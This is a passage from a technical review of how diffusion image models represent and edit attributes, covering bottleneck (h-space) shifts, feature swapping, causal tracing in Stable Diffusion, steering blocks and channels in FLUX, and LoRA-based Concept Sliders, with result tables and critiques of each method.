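| Faces: smiling, sad | 98.4% | 88.1% | 94.9% |
| Faces: Pixar, Neanderthal | 71.6% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
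| Churches: department store, ancient, wooden | 73.2% | 71.8% | 76.8% |

DiffusionCLIP did better at changing the style of a whole picture, which Asyrp seldom does. Asyrp mostly edits the main object.

The Neanderthals are a good example of how a shift can control the image even if the model doesn't use that direction in ordinary generation. The model was trained on photographs of celebrities, so it presumably never draws a Neanderthal without the shift. Training a shift with CLIP can still find a combination of brow, jaw and nose that the second half of the network turns into one. Similarly, a trained smile shift doesn't establish that the model uses that direction when it draws a smile without the shift.

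Kwon and colleagues also trained shifts at other layers of the same U-Net. Shifts at the first six layers hardly changed the image. Shifts at the layers just before and after the bottleneck produced the desired edits but were hard to tune, and shifts at later layers caused severe artifacts. These results favor editing at the bottleneck, but the partial success at neighboring layers suggests that the attributes are not represented only there.

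### Swapping features between pictures

Swapping features between two generated pictures is a better test of whether the features causally affect the output, because both sets come from ordinary generation and neither was trained to produce an effect. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck features of two samples at all steps, traits such as gender moved with the features, but each picture kept its own background. The bottleneck therefore influences who appears in the picture but does not determine everything in it.

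Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, ran a similar test on inverted photographs. They replaced the bottleneck features of one photograph with those of another, using the asymmetric step. The resulting image showed the person from the second photograph with the colors and background of the first, but was badly distorted.

They traced the distortion to a mismatch with the skip connections. Within a single generation, the length of h_t correlates with the length of the skip features that join it in the next layer. The correlation was mostly above 0.3 and was strongest in the early steps. Between h_t from one picture and skip features from another, it was close to zero. Jeong and colleagues therefore blend the two sets of features in a way that preserves the original length:

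h_t′ = Slerp(h_t, h_t^content · ‖h_t‖ / ‖h_t^content‖, γ)

Slerp, or spherical interpolation, moves from one vector to the other along an arc, and γ sets how far. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors of length 1, a vector on the straight line has length 0.71, while one on the arc still has length 1. On 5,000 pairs of faces, Slerp gave the best Fréchet inception distance, 32.09, compared with 36.89 for blending along a straight line and 49.94 for adding the two sets of features. The faces blended with Slerp also looked most like the person whose features were blended in.

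To learn which traits the bottleneck features transfer, Jeong and colleagues asked 50 people which of the two source photographs each trait in the resulting image came from.

| Trait | Share who chose the photograph that supplied bottleneck features |
|---|---|
| Glasses | 94.4% |
| Jaw line | 75.3% |
| Nose | 71.9% |
| Expression | 63.3% |
| Eyes | 56.4% |
| Makeup | 9.3% |
| Skin color | 5.9% |
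| Hair color | 4.3% |

Shape mostly came from the bottleneck features and color from the original photograph. The division is probably less sharp than it appears in the table, because the full method also adjusts x_t after each blend to bring back elements of the original photograph. Jeong and colleagues point out that this restores its makeup and hair color. But plain replacement, which doesn't include this adjustment, also kept the original photograph's colors. The result also fits the earlier finding that color follows the initial noise closely, because the noise can reach the output through the skip connections without passing through the bottleneck.

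The bottleneck carries different information in different models. In a model trained on images of churches, it carried the rough shape of the building, and in one trained on bedrooms, it carried the layout of the room, including the position of the bed.

### Directions without a text description

Haas and colleagues found semantic directions without CLIP by applying principal component analysis to the bottleneck features of generated faces. Leading components changed the pose, age, gender and smile of new faces. Random directions of equal length had little effect.

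These components are better evidence about the model than a shift trained to satisfy CLIP, because they come from differences among faces the model ordinarily generates. The comparison with random directions is less informative than it looks, because in a space of 32,768 dimensions only about 1/180 of a random vector's length typically lies along any given direction. A random vector would therefore have little effect even if only a few dozen directions mattered and none of them matched a nameable attribute. People matched the components to age or smiling by looking at the edited faces and naming what changed.

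To find a direction for a chosen attribute, Haas and colleagues labeled generated faces with a classifier and compared the features of faces that had the attribute with those of faces that lacked it:

v = mean of h_t with the attribute − mean of h_t without it

Finding a smile direction of this kind took fewer examples in the bottleneck than in the initial noise. This is expected because most of the bottleneck features come from steps where the face has already begun to form.

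The directions were often entangled, so that an edit to one attribute also changed others. If v is the direction for one attribute and u the direction for another that should stay the same, a projection removes their overlap:

v′ = v − (v · u / u · u) · u

Haas and colleagues report that this simple correction helps to separate attributes, but it can only remove overlap between the two vectors. If the second half of the network links glasses with age, a glasses direction with no age component could still make a face look older.

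They also looked for directions that, unlike the principal components, are specific to one image. These are the leading singular vectors of the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to h_t, and a small shift of h_t along them changes the output most.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, used the bottleneck to find directions in the noisy state x_t. They measure a small change dx in x_t by the size of the change it causes in h_t:

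‖dh‖² = dxᵀ Jᵀ J dx

where J is the matrix of derivatives of h_t with respect to x_t. They then move x_t along the directions for which this quantity is largest, and leave h_t itself alone. The singular patterns that Wang and colleagues took from x_t alone had unpredictable effects, and this method avoids part of that problem because it takes account of how the network responds. But the directions still hold only near one particular x_t. The measure also gives zero length to any change that travels only through the skip connections, so it may miss some changes of color.

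### Sparse features at the bottleneck

More recent work with sparse autoencoders also addresses entanglement. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *CASL* that a smile direction found by Asyrp is a mixture of several simpler directions, some of which affect identity or hairstyle. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the same 8 × 8 bottleneck. It represents the 512 numbers at each position with 65,536 units, only a few of which are strongly active at a time.

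They then trained a linear map from the units to a shift in h_t:

Δh = W · z + b

Here z holds the units' activities, and training adjusts W and b with a CLIP objective like Asyrp's. For each attribute, the method keeps only the unit with the largest weights in W and adds its contribution, multiplied by a chosen strength, at about 50 steps in the first half of denoising.

He and colleagues score an edit by how much a classifier's output changes for the intended attribute, divided by the average change for all other labeled attributes. They also use a face-recognition network to score how closely the person's identity after the edit matches the original, with 1 being a perfect match. Inverting and regenerating a photograph without editing it gives an identity score of 0.94.

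| Attribute | Precision, Asyrp | Precision, CASL | Identity, Asyrp | Identity, CASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.20 | 4.47 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Big nose | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Young | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Beard | 1.74 | 2.16 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Blond hair | 1.17 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

The precision scores come from 32 images per attribute and vary widely between images. For "young", the standard deviations are 1.12 and 1.22, so a difference of 0.13 means little. Only the gain for smiling is clearly too large to be easily explained by chance. The score also counts a change in the wrong direction as a success, because it uses the absolute size of the change.

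CASL's advantage in preserving identity is larger and appears for every attribute. Some of it may come from milder edits, since He and colleagues chose the edit strength for each attribute by eye, and CASL's images matched the text less closely than Asyrp's for three of the five attributes. He and colleagues also trained their version of Asyrp on 100 images, a tenth as many as Kwon and colleagues used.

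He and colleagues describe the edit as a causal test of whether a unit corresponds to a concept. But the vector it adds is a column of W, which was trained with CLIP to produce a smile, rather than the vector that the autoencoder associates with the unit. The unit only determines where on the grid the vector is added and how strong it is. A unit that was active around every mouth, smiling or not, could therefore pass the test. A more direct test would change the unit's activity and use the autoencoder's decoder to turn the result back into bottleneck features.

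Editing more units also made the edits less precise, although classifiers could identify smiles much better from 16 units than from one. So some units that help detect an attribute are not good for controlling it.

### Beyond aligned faces

Most of these experiments used models that generate one kind of image, mainly celebrity portraits with the eyes and mouth in nearly the same place. h_t is a spatial grid, so a smile shift can change just the few positions that cover the mouth, and it will work on other portraits because their mouths are at the same positions. If the face were in a corner of the picture, the same vector might change the background instead. Good results across thousands of aligned faces therefore don't show that the direction represents smiling in general.

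Results on less uniform pictures support this concern. Haas and colleagues found the directions for churches and bedrooms harder to interpret than those for faces. Kwon and colleagues tested a model trained on ImageNet, whose pictures cover a thousand classes, and found that its bottleneck features are not divided by class. For example, a single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange each had different features. They could still edit the pictures, but only after collecting similar images to learn the shift from.

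Choosing directions also takes a lot of human judgment. People decide which principal components to name, how far to push them and which examples to publish. Kwon and colleagues did at least choose in the rival method's favor in one case, showing the best result they could find for shifts in the noise estimate.

*GeoNaviDiff* (2026) uses the asymmetric step with the same three phases, and *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) applies it to artistic style in a latent diffusion model, the same type of model as Stable Diffusion. In that model, the bottleneck features of paintings by different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels tested. The bottleneck features therefore carry information about style, even though Asyrp's original edits rarely changed style.

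In Stable Diffusion, Jeong and colleagues' content injection only partly worked as it did in the face models. More of the content moved with the bottleneck features, and the division between shape and color was less clear. They suggest this is because the model works on compressed images. Unlike the face models, Stable Diffusion also takes a prompt, which enters the U-Net through cross-attention at several other levels, where an edit to the bottleneck doesn't reach it.

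## Other layers, skip connections and transformers without a bottleneck

Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) swapped features between pictures to find out how much the bottleneck matters in Stable Diffusion (*Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*). They generated picture A from one prompt and saved its features at every step. Then they generated picture B from the same initial noise with another prompt, and overwrote one group of its features with those of A.

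| Features copied from A | Effect on picture B |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Almost none |
| Skip connections nearest the bottleneck | Small |
| Skip connections at the 16 × 16 grid | Takes on A's layout and shapes, keeps its own colors and textures |
| Next group outward | Random distortions |
| Outermost skip connections | Looks like a blend of the two pictures' pixels |

The result for the bottleneck is the opposite of what Haas and colleagues found in face models, where gender transferred with the bottleneck features. It also seems to conflict with Jeong and colleagues' content injection, which transferred content in Stable Diffusion. But their method used Asyrp's asymmetric step, which amplifies any change to the bottleneck and so could reveal an effect too weak to notice in ordinary sampling.

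At the 16 × 16 grid, swapping features between images of an elephant and a zebra produced the elephant's silhouette and savannah with the zebra's stripes and color scheme. Two of the three skip connections at this level produced nearly all of this effect. One alone carried the outline of the main object and the other alone changed very little, but together they determined the layout of the whole picture. Changing one connection at a time would have missed most of this effect.

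On a scale of 1,000 steps, the connections used in the first 150 had little effect. Apart from those steps, the connections used in the first half determined the main object, and those used in the second half determined the background.

### The same roles at different depths

Schaerf extended the experiment to every layer of several models and found the same three roles in almost all the models. Some layers set the picture's structure, some its content, and some its colors and surface detail, but no layer determined the whole picture.

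| Model | Where the most influential layers are |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 | Late in the shrinking half of the U-Net |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Bottleneck and early in the enlarging half |
| Kandinsky, another text-to-image U-Net | Enlarging half |

The order of the roles also varies, with the surface layers coming before the content layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but after them in most of the other models. *DuoLoRA* (2025) reports a related division in Stable Diffusion XL, where scaling down the coarse-grid layers weakened content and scaling down the finer-grid layers weakened style. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which are transformers, also have the three roles.

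The bottleneck matters a good deal in one U-Net and hardly at all in another, so a layer's position in the architecture is a poor guide to what it does. However, the evidence is a set of example pictures, and Schaerf assigned the layers' roles by eye. The roles also overlap, since the silhouette of an elephant is arguably both structure and content.

Schaerf uses the varying positions to argue against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models converge on similar internal representations because they learn from the same world. But three roles recur in nearly every model, which could also support the hypothesis.

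Layers near the bottleneck also carry class information, even in a small U-Net that takes no text input. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, trained linear probes on the activations of a CIFAR-10 model and found the clearest class information in the deeper blocks, with grids of 4 × 4 and 8 × 8. During generation, the probes predicted the class of the finished picture even at high noise, but they did little better than guessing on real photographs with the same amount of noise added. Chen and colleagues found the same gap between generated pictures and noised photographs for smiles.

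The steering method used a direction learned from lightly noised photographs, usually added in the last block before the bottleneck. A separate correction to the image handled the noisiest steps. The model then produced the requested class 96.6% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a method that follows a classifier's gradients.

### Causal tracing

Swapping features shows what a layer can carry from one picture to another. Causal tracing is a stricter way to look for a single attribute, because it tests whether one activation is enough to bring back something that a damaged prompt has lost. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it from research on language models:

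1. Generate a picture from a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and save the activations.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh" and generate again, which removes the style.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but copy one layer's activations from the undamaged run at every step.
4. Use CLIP to check whether the picture matches the original prompt again.

They traced objects, styles, colors and actions in an early version of Stable Diffusion, using 560 prompts for style alone. People first judged a small set of pictures to decide what CLIP score should count as a recovery.

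In the U-Net, many layers could restore an attribute, especially in the upsampling half, and these layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer, which relates image positions to each other rather than to the prompt, restored style but not objects, colors or actions. Cross-attention at the bottleneck restored only actions.

Basu and colleagues' test doesn't quite establish their conclusion that the U-Net stores its knowledge of attributes in many places. They copied activations from a run in which the Van Gogh house was already taking shape, so a layer can pass the test just by carrying the half-finished picture. When they damaged the entire prompt embedding instead of one name, restoring some layers still brought the picture close to the original, which fits this explanation. Tracing also restores one layer at a time, so it would miss layers that work only in combination,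 like the two skip connections.

In the text encoder, by contrast, only the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token passed the test, and this was true for all four kinds of attribute.

The structure of the encoder may explain why. A repair in the first layer can still spread through the remaining layers to the end token and the padding. A repair in one of the last layers fixes only one position, after the corruption has already reached the padding, and Yu and colleagues showed that padding alone carries enough content to generate a dog. If so, the decisive activation is where the word's meaning spreads to the rest of the prompt, not necessarily where the model stores it.

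### Newer models break the pattern

A year later, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on more models.

| Model | Text encoder | Single decisive state in the encoder | Decisive layers in the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | Yes | Many |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Larger CLIP | Yes | Many |
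| Stable Diffusion XL | Two CLIP encoders | No | About 5% |
| DeepFloyd IF | T5 | No | No strong ones |

The single state appeared only in models that rely on one CLIP encoder. In models with two encoders, a repair in one may leave the damage in the other. In T5, every token attends to the words after it as well as those before it, so the meaning of a phrase need not be concentrated in one token.

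Because tracing no longer gave usable results, Basu and colleagues tried a different intervention, LocoGen, which gives a few neighboring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. If most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", two receive "a house in the style of a painting", and the style disappears, then the style enters the image through those two layers. The table shows the first layer of the most effective group for each kind of attribute. "Facts" are things like who the president of the United States is.

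| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

The groups contained two to five layers, out of 70 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion XL. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures and confirmed the intended change in 92.58% of their judgments. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from another generator, had the same sites as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so fine-tuning doesn't necessarily move them. In DeepFloyd IF, the site depended on the prompt. The British monarch's identity entered from layer 6 and the American president's from layer 12.

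*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) found an even clearer case in Stable Diffusion XL, for words that appear in the image, as on a shop sign. Giving a new prompt only to layers 55 to 57 raised a score for how well the lettering matched the new text from 0.19 to 0.32. Giving it to all 70 layers raised the score only to 0.34 and changed the background almost three times as much.

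These results are compatible with the earlier finding that attributes are spread out, because a style can enter at two layers and then be present in dozens. Changing the prompt at a few layers shows where the text has its influence, whereas restoring activations identifies the layers that can carry the result.

### Editing the weights at these sites

Both studies used the sites to remove or change concepts permanently. In the text encoder, Basu and colleagues changed one matrix in the first self-attention layer, with a formula that needs no training:

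W = (λW′ + Σ v_i k_iᵀ)(λI + Σ k_i k_iᵀ)⁻¹

W′ is the original matrix, k_i is its input for a phrase to change, such as "Van Gogh", and v_i is its original output for the replacement, such as "a painting". The number λ controls how strongly the new matrix stays close to the old one. With a single phrase and an input k of length 1, the new output is

W · k = (λW′k + v) / (λ + 1)

If λ is 0.1, the output for "Van Gogh" moves 91% of the way to the output for "a painting". The output for inputs perpendicular to k doesn't change. This is why the edit can remove Van Gogh's style and leave Monet's largely intact, as the example pictures show.

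The edit took less than a second and removed styles and objects about as well as fine-tuning, which took around 1,000 times as long. It could also replace one fact with another. When it updated who the American president was, the CLIP score for the former president fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same edit had no useful effect in any of the other eleven self-attention layers.

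Locating the right layer helped here, but the edit's success doesn't show that the layer stored Van Gogh's style. The edit only stopped the name from producing the right embedding. The U-Net's weights are unchanged, so the image model can still paint like Van Gogh if it receives that embedding.

The later method, LocoEdit, applies a similar formula to the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers that LocoGen identifies. Editing only these layers gave better results than editing all the cross-attention layers. LocoEdit worked on the three versions of Stable Diffusion and on OpenJourney, although it removed style less completely from versions 2.1 and XL. It failed on DeepFloyd IF, even at the layers LocoGen identified. Basu and colleagues attribute this failure to the T5 encoder, because the formula changes only the last token of the subject and later tokens carry the same information.

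They also switched off individual neurons in the style layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons weakened an artist's style. Switching off more weakened it further but made the pictures worse, presumably because the same neurons also affect other attributes.

### Blocks and streams in FLUX

FLUX.1 has 57 blocks in a row instead of a U-Net's narrowing and widening halves. Each block reads a *stream*, a list with one vector per token, and adds an update to it. The first 19 are double-stream blocks, where image and text have separate streams that exchange information through joint attention. In the other 38, image and text tokens share one stream and one set of weights.

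*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) looks for the blocks that matter most for a name such as "Albert Einstein" by measuring how much the name's tokens contribute to the image through attention in each block. Giving the highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt suppresses Einstein in the image. *ConceptAttention* (2025) maps where a concept appears in the image. It sends words such as "cat" and "sky" through the network alongside the image, without letting them change the image, and compares the resulting vectors with those of each image patch.

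*One-Step is Enough* (2024) reports that block 18, the last double-stream block (counting from zero), is influential in FLUX.1 schnell, a distilled version of FLUX.1 that needs one to four steps. Removing layers, copying activations and adding directions all showed this. Features that a sparse autoencoder learned in that block also worked in FLUX.1 dev, the slower version.

Butt and colleagues removed the update that block 18 of FLUX adds to the image stream and let the other blocks run normally. The pictures lost the requested hair curl, facial expression or season, and the 38 later blocks did not restore the lost attribute. This is good evidence that FLUX normally uses this update. However, they removed the whole update, not just the part for one attribute, so the loss may reflect a more general disruption.

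They also found that a few patches in the update had lengths 120 to 160 times the median. Removing the longest 1% of patches left the attribute unchanged, so a patch's length alone is a poor sign of its importance.

### Transplanting the largest channels

A channel is one coordinate of the vectors at all patches, or positions, in the image. In diffusion transformers, a few channels have far larger values than the rest, called massive activations. Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* that massive activations carry the meaning of the picture. Earlier work had concluded that they mostly affect fine local detail.

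They ranked the channels in each layer by the absolute value of their mean across tokens, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero in five models, including FLUX.1, FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image. Image quality collapsed, while removing the same number of low-ranked channels did little. This is weak evidence about what the channels represent, because zeroing the largest values also disrupts the scale on which later layers operate, and that alone would probably make quality collapse.

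The channels contain information about where things are in the picture. Turri and colleagues used the values of the top 12 channels in FLUX.2 klein to sort image positions into two groups. At the best layer, one group's overlap with the picture's main subject was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.2 for the lowest-ranked channels.

Their transplant experiment is more informative. They generated two pictures from the same noise with different prompts, and copied the top channels of the source picture into the target picture at every step. Copying worked best when limited to the middle layers, the image stream and the positions of the source's main subject. The table shows results for FLUX.1 schnell. The image similarities come from DINO, a network that compares pictures, and a score near 100 means two pictures are almost identical.

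| Method | Match with both prompts | Similarity to source | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant at the subject's positions | 44.1 | 42.4 | 47.5 |
| Transplant at all positions | 32.4 | 96.3 | 3.1 |
| Averaging activations in all layers | 31.7 | 99.0 | 2.7 |
| Averaging the compressed images | 42.2 | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| One prompt that combines both | 46.5 | 45.4 | 34.2 |

When the transplant covered all positions, the target image became nearly identical to the source. By contrast, swapping Stable Diffusion's bottleneck features had almost no effect, so the middle of a transformer's image stream seems to determine far more of the picture than that bottleneck does.

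The title's "few channels" is misleading for this experiment, though, because the best transplant copied 1,024 of FLUX.1's 3,072 channels. Copying them at many layers and every step also pulls the other channels toward the source. The main comparison doesn't include a transplant of 1,024 ordinary channels, which might have much the same effect.

The averaging baselines are also weaker than they look, because each round of averaging halves the remaining difference from the source, so almost nothing of the target is left after many rounds. Averaging the compressed images in FLUX.1 schnell avoided this problem and came close to the transplant on all three measures.

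### Steering the text stream

In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov edit the text stream instead. They compare activations for about 20 pairs of prompts with and without a concept, such as "a man" and "a man with glasses". They average the differences to get a direction for each text token, then subtract these directions from the text stream after selected double-stream blocks. They subtract more strongly when a classifier trained on the same activations detects the concept. They also change a summary of the prompt that FLUX.1 uses to adjust its blocks.

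Editing a block's update has a different effect from editing its output. A block receives X and adds an update R, so its output is X + R. Suppose the output is X⁻ + R⁻ for one prompt and X⁺ + R⁺ for the other. Replacing only the update gives X⁻ + R⁺, which lacks the difference X⁺ − X⁻ that earlier blocks built up. Changing the output corrects both X and R.

Editing inside the attention layer suppressed the cartoon dog Snoopy about as well as editing the output, but it had more side effects. The Fréchet inception distance between ordinary dog pictures before and after the edit was 56 with the attention edit and 37 with the output edit.

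One direction, measured at the first step, worked as well as a separate direction for every step. Directions also transferred from FLUX.1 schnell to FLUX.1 dev. On prompts likely to produce nudity, dev gave 605 detections without steering, 152 with its own directions and 156 with schnell's. Since the two models are closely related, this doesn't show that directions would transfer to an unrelated transformer.

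Small attributes were harder to remove. The table shows how many pictures from FLUX.1 schnell still contained them.

| Steering strength | Glasses | Hat | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 90.0% | 71.8% |
| 10 | 86.3% | 82.6% | 69.6% |
| 20 | 78.9% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 30 | 52.2% | 47.8% | 47.4% |

At a strength of 10, almost all the smiles remained, but the pictures already differed noticeably from the originals, with a Fréchet inception distance of 59. At a strength of 30, the distance was 94, and nearly half the pictures still had a smile. So the text stream gives good control over whether a character or type of content appears, but much poorer control over facial expression.

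### Straight lines and sudden jumps

SHIFT only has to remove a concept from the image, but a slider also has to produce the stages in between, and moving in a straight line often skips them. When Butt and colleagues steered FLUX.1 from straight to coily hair, the hair stayed straight over much of the range and then suddenly curled. A young face turned elderly in the same way.

They looked for the cause in the activations at block 18. For each of ten concepts they wrote prompts for five ordered stages, such as sobbing, frowning, neutral, smiling and laughing, and generated all five from the same noise. They then measured how far each middle stage lay from the line between the two end stages, on a scale where 0 is on the line and 1 is in a perpendicular direction. The result exceeded 0.4 for every middle stage and was usually above 0.7.

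Part of this distance may come from the wording, because each phrase has its own associations. A chrysalis, for example, is not a mixture of a caterpillar and a butterfly. But the path for hair curl was among the most curved, even though curl is one of the visual attributes closest to a simple scale.

Their method, KANSteer, replaces the line with a curve. One part of a small network, e, turns an activation x into a single number, its position along the concept. The other part, γ, turns a position into a point on the curve. To move by an amount α, the method adds

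γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If γ is a straight line, this vector is the same for every x, as in ordinary steering. If γ bends, the vector depends on the starting position, so moving from straight to wavy hair can take a different direction from moving from curly to coily. The table compares steering along γ with steering along a straight direction fitted to the same five stages. A higher CLIP score means the picture changed more in the direction the text describes, and a lower Fréchet distance means the pictures look more like those made by prompting for each stage.

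| Model | CLIP score, line | CLIP score, curve | Fréchet distance, line | Fréchet distance, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell, 1 step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |

The curve also did better than the line when Butt and colleagues fitted it to the first three stages and used it to reach the other two. The gain for smiling was modest. In one-step generation, the CLIP score rose from 0.160 to 0.184, but the curve also changed the rest of the picture more.

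The curve only partly describes how FLUX represents these attributes. In one-step generation, it left unexplained 47% of the variation in how activations changed between stages, compared with 62% for the line. With four steps, the figures were much closer, at 45% and 49%, although the pictures improved greatly. Some of the sudden jumps may therefore come from the later blocks. In the one-number example of mouths, a smooth change in the noise also made the mouth switch abruptly from neutral to smiling, because the map has a threshold.

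### What takes the bottleneck's place

The best candidate is the image stream in the middle of the transformer. Turri and colleagues found that transplants worked best in the middle layers of all five models they tested, which differ considerably in design. Block 18 of FLUX.1, about a third of the way through, may be particularly important because it is the last block where text and image exchange information as separate streams.

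It is less clear that attributes are concentrated in one block. Both KANSteer and *One-Step is Enough* take their directions from block 18 but add them at every block from 18 onward, so their success doesn't show that block 18 alone is sufficient. A stream also keeps whatever a block adds unless a later block cancels it, so an attribute such as a smile could be readable and controllable at dozens of successive blocks even if only one of them added it.

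## Low-rank weight edits and spaces of fine-tuned models

Basu and colleagues permanently edited the weights at the layers they had located, and each edit removed or replaced a concept. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced weight edits with adjustable strength. One age slider can make a person look slightly older, much older or younger, and turning it off restores the original model.

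Each slider is a LoRA that changes a weight matrix W to W + s · BA, where the user chooses the scale s.

### Training a slider from words

An age slider needs no training pictures, because the original model already predicts different noise for "old person" and "young person". Each training step goes as follows:

1. Start from random noise and denoise it part of the way with the prompt "person".
2. Run the original network on the result three times, with the prompts "person", "old person" and "young person".
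3. Combine the three noise estimates into a target: e(x_t, person) + η · [e(x_t, old person) − e(x_t, young person)].
4. Run the network with the slider attached and the prompt "person", and adjust B and A to bring its estimate closer to the target.

The published code for *Concept Sliders* sets η to 4. If the three estimates for one entry of the array are 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49, the target is 0.50 + 4 · (0.53 − 0.49) = 0.66. After training, the prompt "person" alone should have the same effect as strong guidance toward "old" and away from "young".

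The formula comes from a goal for the finished images. The slider should make an image x more probable if it looks old and less probable if it looks young:

P_new(x | person) ∝ P(x | person) · [P(old | x) / P(young | x)]^η

By Bayes' rule, P(old | x) is proportional to P(x | old) / P(x), and the same holds for "young", so P(x) cancels in the ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of each log probability corresponds to a noise estimate. The result is only approximate at the noisy steps, because reweighting images and then adding noise gives a different distribution from adding noise and then reweighting.

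The prompts "old person" and "young person" can differ in more than age. The documentation for *Concept Sliders* warns that a plain age slider makes all old people male. The remedy is to add up the differences between several pairs of prompts that name the property to keep, such as "old male person" and "young male person", then "old female person" and "young female person". Suppose "old person" moves an estimate by 0.04 because of age and by another 0.03 because the model associates age with men. The 0.03 should mostly disappear between "old female person" and "young female person", since both prompts specify the sex. Other pairs can name races, but the method protects only the properties that someone lists. Sridhar and Vasconcelos later reused it for their slider tokens.

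The code uses rank 4 by default, but the adapted layers vary between versions. For their comparison with CASL, He and colleagues trained sliders on the linear and convolutional layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left out cross-attention. Ezra and colleagues adapted only attention layers.

### The scale and the late start

Raising s at generation strengthens the edit without retraining, and a negative s reverses it. Reversal works best for attributes with a natural opposite, such as expensive and cheap. A glasses slider has a shorter useful range for negative s, because there is nothing more to remove once the glasses are gone.

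The slider stays off during the first steps so the original weights set the layout. Gandikota and colleagues got the best compromise by switching it on between timesteps 850 and 750, on the usual scale from 1,000 (pure noise) down to 0. Switching it on later preserved more of the picture but weakened the edit. The timing is part of the reason the person stays the same, as with Wu and colleagues' delayed change of prompt.

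### Effects and side effects

Gandikota and colleagues compared sliders for Stable Diffusion XL with two other methods on 2,500 images per concept. Prompt-to-Prompt reuses the original picture's cross-attention maps with an edited prompt. "Composition" leaves the weights unchanged and adds guidance toward a second prompt, such as "old person", after a similar late start. In the table, a higher CLIP gain means a stronger match with the requested attribute, and a lower visual change means the picture stayed closer to the original.

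| Edit | CLIP gain, Prompt-to-Prompt | CLIP gain, composition | CLIP gain, slider | Visual change, Prompt-to-Prompt | Visual change, composition | Visual change, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 | 3.14 | 3.93 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 | 5.14 | 5.59 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Rust | 7.67 | 6.67 | 7.60 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

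The age slider changed the person's apparent race or gender in 10% of images, compared with 33% for Prompt-to-Prompt and 38% for composition. The paper also reports ablations, which removed parts of the method to see what each one contributed.

| Version of the age slider | CLIP gain | Visual change | Race or gender changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.93 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Without the preserved properties | 3.39 | 0.17 | 36% |
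| Without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 19% |

Without the preserved properties, the slider changed race or gender about as often as the other two methods did. So most of its advantage on this measure comes from the wording of the training prompts, and one could presumably add the same wording to composition.

The low-rank limit does help, and a milder edit can't be the only reason, since the complete slider also had the largest CLIP gain. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that low-rank training finds the minimal subspace for a concept. Another explanation is that a handful of prompts can't determine millions of free weights, so unrestricted training makes many unintended changes. In that case, the result shows how to train with little data but is little evidence of how the model organizes age.

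Side effects return when sliders are applied at high strength. In *FouRA* (2024), rank-8 sliders tended to change gender and race at scales of 4 and above, despite training on paired attributes. Sliders for transformers came later. According to the documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Concept Sliders for Precise Control of Diffusion Models*, support for FLUX.1 is experimental and results may be worse than with Stable Diffusion XL.

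### Attributes that no word names

For attributes that are hard to describe, Gandikota and colleagues train on pairs of images, A and B, that differ only in the attribute, as Sridhar and Vasconcelos later did. They add noise n to both images and train the slider to reduce

‖e₋(x_t^A) − n‖² + ‖e₊(x_t^B) − n‖²

Here e₋ and e₊ are the network's estimates with the slider at a negative and a positive scale. If B has larger eyes than A, the positive setting has to help denoise large eyes and the negative setting small ones. The rest of the face is the same in both images. A weight change that helped the network reproduce that face at +s would tend to hurt at −s, so training is unlikely to make the slider memorize the face.

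Six to eight image pairs are enough to train a slider, according to Gandikota and colleagues. Their eye-size slider enlarged the eyes to 2.75 times their original area, close to the 2.84 times in the training pairs. Two methods that learn a concept from unpaired examples enlarged the eyes less and changed the pictures more than three times as much. These methods also learned incidental traits of the examples, such as blond hair and blue eyes.

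The pairs can also come from another image generator. In StyleGAN, a GAN for faces, single units control features such as the width of the cheekbones or the distance between the eyes. Gandikota and colleagues changed these units one at a time to produce before-and-after pictures, then trained sliders that made similar changes in a diffusion model.

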